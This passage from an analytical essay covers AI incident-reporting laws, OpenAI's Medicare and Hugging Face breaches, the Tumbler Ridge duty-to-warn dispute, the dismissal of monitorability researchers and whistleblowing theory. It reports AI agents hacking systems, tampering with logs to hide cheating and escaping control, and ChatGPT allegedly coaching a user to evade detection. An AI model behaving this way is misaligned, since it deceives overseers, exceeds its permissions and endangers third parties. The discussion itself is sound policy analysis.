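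Other research supports the lawyers. In 2007, David Studdert and colleagues modelled what would happen if all hospitals disclosed all serious errors. They judged that claims would very probably rise, because most injured patients never sue and many do not know they could. Several American states have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court. In 2019, Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that they appeared to increase it for doctors who do not perform surgery.

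The findings are easier to reconcile if we consider how likely the victim was to find out anyway. Suppose telling the victim costs a company C, hiding the breach and being caught costs K, and the chance of being caught is d. Silence costs less on average if d × K is less than C. If being caught costs three times as much as telling the victim, silence costs less on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three.

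The chance of discovery was high at Hugging Face, because the police had a report and Hugging Face's own investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. Disclosure was probably in OpenAI's interest as well as right. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Kwon admitted that the chance of discovery was low with Medicare, where disclosure led to a task force, a hearing and a possible prosecution.

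A chief executive cannot truthfully tell her board that disclosing a breach is always in the company's interest. It often isn't when only the company knows about the breach, which is when the victim most needs to be told. Lawmakers can change this by making concealment worse for companies or prompt disclosure better for them, for instance by lowering penalties for those that report on time.

### What the reporting laws required

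California, New York and the European Union have all set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable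 suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August at the latest. Counting from then gives these dates.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Did it cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | In force, but the harm fell short of its definition |
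| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed all of these deadlines, but probably none of them applied. California counts an incident as critical if it involves death or injury from stolen or uncontrolled models, or harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The theft of health statistics falls far below that threshold. The EU's AI Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. That exclusion is open to argument because the European Commission expects developers to manage the most serious risks from the start of training, but it is hard to count this breach among those risks.

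The Hugging Face breach is a closer case under Californian law. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI reported that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own logs to hide their cheating. The test was meant to measure hacking, not deceit. A regulator could argue that such attempts are enough, and that OpenAI had to report by 4 August, 15 days after it made the connection. The public can't easily check whether it did, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

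Full compliance with the rules would have done little for Services Australia. All three sets of rules require developers to report to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, but none requires them to tell the organisation their agent broke into. Ordinary privacy laws don't solve this problem, since they generally put the duty to report on whoever holds the data, and Services Australia could not report a breach it didn't know about.

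Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome such a regime. A reporting rule could have made a difference in August only if it covered models in training as well as those on sale, and applied even when the damage was small. It would also have had to require that a named person at the victim organization be notified within a few days and confirm having read the notice, and that a copy go to a national authority that could warn everyone else.

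## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the duty to warn

OpenAI's own agent caused the Medicare breach, so the company plainly owed the victim a warning. A company's duty to strangers is less clear when the danger comes from one of its customers. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, over conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother, her half-brother, five students and an educational assistant in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself.

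### What is established and what is alleged

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the killer's account and that staff had then reviewed it, partly to decide whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral, so OpenAI only closed the account. After the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

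Accounts of the debate inside OpenAI come mostly from anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to call the police. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed claim that two employees who reviewed the shooter's account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

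The most disputed claim is about who rejected that advice. In suits filed on 2 September, teachers and students who survived the attack said the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and that the company had put its reputation first. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). As quoted there, Kwon did not say who had made the decision.

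Less is known about the second account. Mark Follman of *Mother Jones*, who read large parts of both chat histories, reported that ChatGPT explained to Van Rootselaar why OpenAI had flagged the first account and advised her to present violent requests as fiction. OpenAI would not tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.

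Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in a public letter for not reporting the first account. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, later accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, as The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported. On 21 September, the province sued OpenAI and Altman in California. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province and the local school district accuse them of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and want changes to ChatGPT and damages, including the cost of a new school.

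By November there were 41 suits, and on 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. It argued that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech and that it had no duty to alert the police. It had also asked to move the case to British Columbia, and Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear that request on 17 December. On 3 December she ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions for material such as instructions for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

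### What *Tarasoff* decided

American law does not generally require people to warn a stranger about somebody else's violence. The main exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman. Poddar did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. According to a lawsuit by Tarasoff's parents, Moore's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

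The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to other people. The duty begins when the therapist concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have concluded this by the standards of the profession. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. An honest, competent judgment that turns out to be wrong is not a breach. The court allowed a claim against the therapists but not against the campus police, who had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

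California later narrowed the duty. In 1980, its Supreme Court found that a county did not have to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill a child there, because he had not identified a specific child. Under a 1985 statute, therapists are liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

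Justice William Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, predicted that the ruling would increase violence because dangerous patients would stop confiding in therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing American states, and found that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. The effect is surprisingly large, given how few killers are in therapy when they kill, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a stricter duty to warn saves lives.

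### Therapist, telephone company or social network

OpenAI told the court, correctly, that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A therapist also differs from them in that she knows her patients, is trained to judge whether they are dangerous and can sometimes have them confined. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that a psychiatrist forms an opinion of what a patient says during the conversation, whereas an AI system simply has the conversation (*Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review*, 2026).

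His point applies less once an employee has read the chats. By the end of the review in June 2025, people at OpenAI had formed opinions about Van Rootselaar, and the case for a duty like a therapist's is strongest from then on. Even so, the plaintiffs would face a problem under the 1985 statute, because a therapist who had heard the same things might not have owed the school's pupils a warning. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, *Mother Jones* found that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. OpenAI says that the user sent more than 10,000 messages and that none mentioned the school.

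A telephone company has no such duty because it does not listen to calls, and the law mostly forbids it from doing so. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, makes a similar comparison with email in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. He argues that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. This is a good argument against making companies monitor conversations, but it is weaker as a defence of OpenAI, which already scanned conversations and had read the shooter's.

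The US Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers, such as telephone and email companies, may disclose. It lets them inform the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If the Act did apply, it would have allowed OpenAI to make a report only in an emergency, so the company's insistence on imminent danger had some basis in existing law.

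Social networks operate most like OpenAI, since they also scan what users write, send some of it to reviewers and ban people. American courts have been reluctant to hold them liable for users' violence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul by failing to keep the Islamic State off their services. The Court relied on how passive the companies had been. ChatGPT is less passive because it writes half of every conversation, and if Follman's account is right, it helped Van Rootselaar avoid detection. Posts on a social network also usually have other readers who can call the police, whereas only OpenAI could see Van Rootselaar's conversations.

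None of the three comparisons settles what OpenAI owed as a matter of ordinary morality. A hotel cleaner who finds plans for a shooting in a guest's room is not a therapist either, but she ought to tell somebody, because she knows about a grave danger that others don't and can report it with little trouble to herself. OpenAI's reviewers were in much the same position, except that they had to work out whether the plans were real.

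### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose OpenAI's systems flag 10,000 accounts, and 10 of them belong to people who intend violence. With a low threshold for reporting, reviewers report 9 of those 10 people to the police but wrongly report about 500 others. They judge 95 per cent of the harmless users correctly, yet only about one report in 57 concerns someone who intends violence. With a higher threshold, they report 5 of the 10 and wrongly report 50 others.

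| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Intend violence, reported | 9 | 5 |
| Intend violence, missed | 1 | 5 |
| Wrongly reported | 500 | 50 |
| Share of reports that are right | 1.8 per cent | 9.1 per cent |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one identifies 4 more people who intend violence but adds 450 wrongful reports. If reporting such a person has a one in four chance of preventing an attack, the lower threshold prevents, on average, one more attack for every 450 additional wrongful reports. If the chance is one in forty, because most of these people would never have acted or the police could do nothing, it prevents one for every 4,500.

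Whether either drawback is acceptable depends on what a wrongful report does to someone. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement in February that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. In June 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, after going to her home to check on her well-being. Leyton-Brown points to parents who fell under suspicion because automated systems had flagged a bath-time photograph of their child. A phone call from a trained officer would do much less damage, so the right threshold for reporting depends partly on how the police respond.

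More reports also mean that police see more private conversations. Mike Zajko, a sociologist who studies internet policy, told BetaKit that companies like OpenAI already hold vast amounts of sensitive information, and that mandatory reporting would add to concerns about surveillance. A badly designed law could make this much worse. If a company were liable for every threat it missed but not for wrongful reports, its lawyers would advise it to report users on even slight suspicion.

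OpenAI has lowered its threshold for notifying the police, though it still requires a credible and imminent risk. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company said that it "may refer" cases involving an imminent threat to other people. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that the company notifies the police when it finds a credible and imminent risk. A case can now meet the criteria even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a date. O'Leary told Solomon that under these rules OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

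The new wording is better because people who plan violence seldom supply all the details. Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar view in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case about when public safety overrides even lawyer-client confidentiality. A man accused of sexual assault had told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill sex workers in one part of Vancouver. The Court asked how clear, serious and imminent the danger was. It accepted that the target could be an identifiable group, and that a threat with no date could be imminent if it was clear and grave enough to create a sense of urgency.

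### What a reviewer and an executive may weigh

Someone who reviews flagged accounts, like someone who reviews models, should not let the company's interests affect her estimate of the danger, nor her sympathy for the user. If she thinks a visit from the police might provoke the user, she should state that separately. A reviewer who disagrees with the decision can put her dissent in writing, ask a mental health expert for a second opinion and take the case to a more senior person. The company should answer her quickly and give its reasons.

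Besides the danger, an executive may weigh privacy, the harm that police contact might do, and the risk that users in distress will stop talking to ChatGPT if they fear the police, which was Clark's worry about therapy. But she should weigh these things openly. "Credible and imminent" sounds like a finding of fact, and an executive who cares about privacy can be tempted to call a threat not credible when she means that it is credible but not worth reporting. The reviewers then cannot tell whether she rejected their evidence or accepted it and made a different trade-off.

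The company's reputation should not count at all, for the same reason it should not count when deciding whether to tell victims about a breach. It is also a poor guide because it can support either choice. When OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned chats and might call the police, Noor Al-Sibai reported in *Futurism* that the reaction was furious. Six months later, the public was angry that OpenAI had not called the police. An executive trying to avoid bad publicity would have had reason to stay silent in August and to report six months later, even if the danger was the same.

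The allegation about Lehane's team matters because a policy officer's job includes protecting the company's standing with governments and the press. Even an honest policy officer is therefore badly placed to make a decision that should ignore that standing. If Kwon is right, OpenAI avoided this conflict, and it could settle much of the argument by saying which position had the final say.

### Whether an overruled reviewer may go to the police

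A reviewer who believes that someone may die, and whose managers refuse to act, has a strong reason to call the police herself. Ordinary morality would expect a stranger who saw the same messages to call. Her managers may protect users' privacy, but it is not clear that they may order her to stay silent about a threat to life, since even therapists and lawyers have exceptions to confidentiality for such cases.

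There is a serious argument against letting reviewers go to the police on their own. If any of a dozen reviewers may do so whenever she disagrees with a decision, the company will in effect report whatever its most worried reviewer would report. In the example above, wrongful reports could rise well past 500. Users also need to know that an employee who dislikes what they wrote cannot send it to the authorities on her own. And a reviewer usually has less information than her managers, who may know that an expert has looked at the case or that the police have already been told.

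So she needs stronger grounds to act alone than to recommend a report. She should have specific evidence of a threat to kill or gravely injure people, have taken it to the most senior person she can reach in the time available, and know that nobody outside the company who could act has the information. If she meets these conditions, she may call the police and give them only what they need to find the person and judge the danger. If the threat is also clear and imminent, she ought to call. The usual requirement for whistleblowers to try internal channels first still applies, but she may have only hours to do so.

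On the public evidence, a reviewer who judged Van Rootselaar's threat credible in June 2025 could have justified calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Whether the reviewer had a duty to call is much less clear. Experienced colleagues disagreed about the case, and the chats apparently gave no date. A call may also achieve little, as in 1969, when Moore told the police about Poddar and they let Poddar go.

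A company can make this choice rarer by giving dissenting reviewers a way to appeal. For example, OpenAI could let any reviewer send a rejected recommendation to an independent clinician with the power to refer it to the police within a day. That would preserve a single threshold while ensuring that no one with a stake in the company's image makes the final decision.

### Whether OpenAI's silence was defensible

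OpenAI claimed that it was permitted to keep a user's violent conversations from the police unless they showed a credible and imminent danger. The first of the four questions is whether this permission serves the purpose of a legitimate institution. In general it does, because people use the service to write crime fiction or talk about dark thoughts, and it would be far less useful if it reported them for doing so. This reason is weaker for a user OpenAI had already banned for misusing the service to further violence. Users also had no promise of complete secrecy, because OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware.

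The permission is weakest on the second question, whether anyone else could weigh the information OpenAI had not passed on. The police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns but did not know about the chats, and OpenAI probably did not know about the visits. Only OpenAI could have brought the two together, by sharing what it knew. Banning her protected the company's service, but it told the police nothing and left the public exposed to someone who could open another account.

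The third question is difficult because people on both sides of the reporting threshold bear the risk. A parent in Tumbler Ridge could reasonably accept that OpenAI will not report every violent story, since her own child might write one, but she could hardly accept a threshold that the company had set in private and applied with no outside check. Canada has begun to provide such a check. CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported in April that the country's AI Safety Institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols. But OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

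OpenAI's best defence is that hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Eight months before the attack, its staff saw one disturbing account among a great many, and nothing in it mentioned the school. A report might have led only to another police visit to a house they already knew. And if reading a user's chats makes a company liable for whatever the user does later, companies will have a reason to stop reading them, which would leave everyone less safe.

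The families' best argument is that OpenAI did not need to predict a massacre to decide whether the police should know what it knew. The police are trained to assess such threats and had the power to question the shooter and look for weapons. If the plaintiffs are right about the reviewers, the company's own staff thought the police should be told. A mistaken report would have put one family through one more police visit, a much smaller harm than the possible loss of several lives.

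If reviewers did find the threat credible, the families have the stronger argument about this account, but OpenAI's argument is more persuasive against a general duty to report violent conversations, which would extend the harms of reporting to thousands of users. A legal duty could address both arguments if it applied only after a trained person had reviewed the conversations and found a credible threat to life, and if it protected companies that judged carefully but were wrong.

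The fourth question is when the permission lapses. OpenAI set that limit too late by waiting for signs of imminent planning, and has since moved it. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the outlet asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI had a reason to recheck the accounts it had already banned for violence. By its own description of the new rules, that check would have led it to report Van Rootselaar's first account to the police before the shooting.

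## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the limits of confidentiality

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers say that they were doing their jobs. An OpenAI employee who thinks a user may kill someone can call the police, but there is no obvious authority to tell if she thinks a new kind of model will be too hard to control, and much of her evidence is likely to be a trade secret.

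### Two accounts of the dismissals

All three researchers worked on ways to tell whether a model is doing what people want. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of cheating or deceit. Before joining OpenAI, the three helped write a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor models in this way, called monitorability. By summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new architectures that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less.

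*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Hindustan Times' reprint of a later *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes what happened next. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one by August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that examined the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him both on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

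On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, by Balesni's account, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

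Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the leak and pointed out that the leak had undermined their work on limits that all companies would accept. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

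OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They alleged a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

| In dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
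|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | The stated reasons were a pretext |
| Contact with outsiders | It went outside established procedures | It was part of their work, under rules OpenAI was still writing |
| Use of Signal | Not approved, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

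### What the public record leaves open

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, when they did so or who received it. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further detail and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. The three also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. OpenAI has not said whether this is the wider breach it referred to.

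Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. According to Korbak and colleagues' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, so the company evidently tolerates a good deal of public dissent. Disappearing messages are a poor way to conduct an inquiry, because nobody can later check who told whom what. Alabama's subpoena over the Hugging Face attack gave the company another reason to want staff to keep records, but OpenAI's statement of 9 October doesn't mention this, and it is not publicly known whether any of the deleted messages concerned the attack.

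Other evidence favours the researchers. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company then told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself, so it has given no specific public reason for her dismissal. OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear also seems to conflict with the researchers' account that it was still developing its rules during the Hugging Face inquiry. Both could be true if a long-standing rule protected model designs while the rules for dealing with METR were new, but OpenAI has not explained which rule anyone broke.

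The public can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good policy when it protects the employee, but these employees want to know the reasons. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni inviting the company to write to the employees directly if it has specific concerns. OpenAI could do that without publishing anything. Its Safety and Security Committee could also hire an outside lawyer to compare the evidence with the policies in force at the time.

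The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut ties with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the terms bar the evaluator Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

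Even good access is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Suppose five employees notice the same fault, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 3 per cent, but it rises to 59 per cent if fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 10 per cent. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a company needs to explain a dismissal like this one even if it was justified.

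### What confidentiality protects

People who join an AI developer promise to keep its secrets. How far that promise binds them depends on the reasons for the secrecy, and the usual reasons apply to different kinds of information.

| Reason for secrecy | What it covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Architectures, training methods, product plans | The fact that a model failed a safety test |
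| Security against theft | Model weights, passwords, details of defences | A warning to directors or officials that the defences are weak |
| Dangerous knowledge | Weapons instructions, software flaws nobody has repaired | The fact that a model can supply such things |
| Colleagues' trust | Draft opinions, private messages, other people's email | Evidence of serious wrongdoing |

Treating confidential information as a company's property protects its investment, because a rival that got a training method for free could profit from research it hadn't paid for. As with system cards, this reason doesn't apply to a bad test result, which is worth hiding only because customers and officials would act differently if they knew about it.

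Security is a stronger reason for confidentiality. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would have the model without its owner's safeguards. The reason for keeping dangerous knowledge secret is stronger still, because the information itself could harm the public. Even an employee who leaves the company in disgust has a duty not to publish instructions for making a weapon.

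Safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other to keep some conversations private. A researcher will be slower to admit that a result frightens her if she expects to read her words in the news. But this privacy exists to help people speak candidly about problems, so using it to hide a problem is unfair.

The article in The Information included both safety information and proprietary technical details. The safety information was that Astra revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card two days later that it was less able to monitor the model. The proprietary details concerned how the technique works, and they may also be dangerous to publish because rivals could copy it. Pachocki worried about setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor, which the three researchers also wanted to prevent. Someone who leaked the method to warn the public could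 therefore have made the problem worse.

In October, Anthropic set a similar limit when it gave METR's staff access much like an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with them but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. However, an architecture may be what makes a model hard to monitor. A developer can keep the design from the public and still let a few evaluators who are bound to secrecy examine how it affects monitoring.

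A confidentiality agreement can excuse an employee's silence about a serious danger only while someone with the authority to address the danger knows about it. Once the people in the company who know have refused to act, the agreement can still limit how much she reveals, but it can't justify telling no one else.

### Two theories of whistleblowing

The American business ethicist Richard De George developed the standard account of whistleblowing in the early 1980s, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He thought employees are permitted to go public if they meet three conditions:

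1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to employees or the public.
2. They have reported the danger and their moral concern to their immediate superior.
3. If the superior does nothing effective, they have exhausted the company's internal procedures, going as far as the board if they can.

Going public becomes a duty if they meet two more:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right.
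5. They have good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the risk to themselves.

Michael Davis criticized this account in "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996). He observed that whistleblowers often suffer badly and seldom prevent the harm. Some reveal deception that has not physically hurt anyone. Roger Boisjoly is one of the most admired whistleblowers in engineering, yet the Challenger astronauts were already dead when he told the Rogers Commission what had happened at Thiokol, so his testimony could not have saved them.

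Davis based the duty on complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong. In his theory, someone must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she belongs to voluntarily, the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. The last two conditions must be true, and she must be justified in believing them. On this account, Boisjoly had to testify because his silence would have helped Thiokol mislead the inquiry.

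De George and Davis disagree about who has the duty. De George would impose it on an accountant who found proof of a deadly fault, if she could do something about it. Under Davis's theory, she has no such duty if her own work contributed nothing to the fault. This seems too lenient, though ordinary morality would still require her to help in an emergency. De George is lenient in a different way, because he excuses someone who helped cause a danger if she reasonably expects her efforts to fail.

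Under either theory, the three researchers were not clearly whistleblowers before their dismissal. By their own account, they spoke to managers, a director and outsiders whom OpenAI had approved. OpenAI says some of those conversations went beyond what it had approved. Even if that is right, sharing a document with a safety researcher is very different from publishing it.

De George's conditions apply more directly to whoever spoke to The Information. A design that people can't monitor could plausibly lead to serious harm. But Balesni says he was still discussing the matter with a board member and an executive in August, and a worried colleague could also have gone to the Safety and Security Committee. Unless the leaker knew that these routes had failed, De George would judge the leak premature. Davis would ask whether OpenAI was doing something wrong that the leaker's work supported. Considering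 a new architecture is not wrong in itself, but using one while assuring the public that monitoring was as good as ever would be wrong.

The open letter is easier to defend. The researchers could no longer raise concerns internally, they revealed no design details, and they asked for changes that OpenAI claimed to support. De George's conditions permitted them to publish the letter but probably did not require them to, because they had no documents showing that OpenAI was about to abandon monitoring. Davis's theory gives the same result, because they did not accuse OpenAI of a wrong to which their work still contributed.

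### Warnings about harm that has not happened

De George's conditions suit a product with a known defect. An engineer could show an impartial observer crash tests of a Pinto, but nobody can show comparable evidence for a catastrophe that has never happened. An employee who has to prove that the harm will happen may not be able to do so until it has happened.

One answer is to require less evidence for a confidential report than for a public one. Let B be the good that a report does if the danger is real, C the harm it does if the danger is not, and p the chance that the danger is real. A report is expected to do more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, if p is greater than C ÷ (B + C). A false alarm to a regulator wastes some officials' time, so B might be 20 times C. The employee should then report a danger that she thinks has about a 5 per cent chance of being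 real. Publishing a secret design might do much more harm if she is mistaken. If B is only twice C, she should think the chance is at least 33 per cent before she publishes.

Davis's theory deals with future harm better in one respect, because a company can do wrong before anybody gets hurt. In a suit filed on 16 November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an employee who helped write those assurances and later learned that they were false would have had a duty to correct them, even if no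 agent had yet attacked anyone.

When OpenAI employees published an open letter about AI risks in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. The criticism was reasonable, since vague warnings are hard to act on, but the signatories were protesting against confidentiality agreements that they said stopped them from voicing their concerns. They needed someone they could safely give the details to.

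### From exit agreements to "A Right to Warn"

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

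He gave his version in a podcast interview that June, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses it at length. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. By his account, OpenAI first gave him a formal warning and later told him that the memo was a major reason for dismissing him. OpenAI accused him of leaking a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing documents this way was normal at the time. OpenAI denied that his raising concerns had led to his departure.

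Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles that of 2026. Both times, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing information with outsiders, and they replied that they had removed the secrets and followed normal practice. After Aschenbrenner's dismissal, the company had more than two years to write an unmistakable rule about what staff may show outside researchers. The resemblance doesn't prove, however, that OpenAI was punishing dissent.

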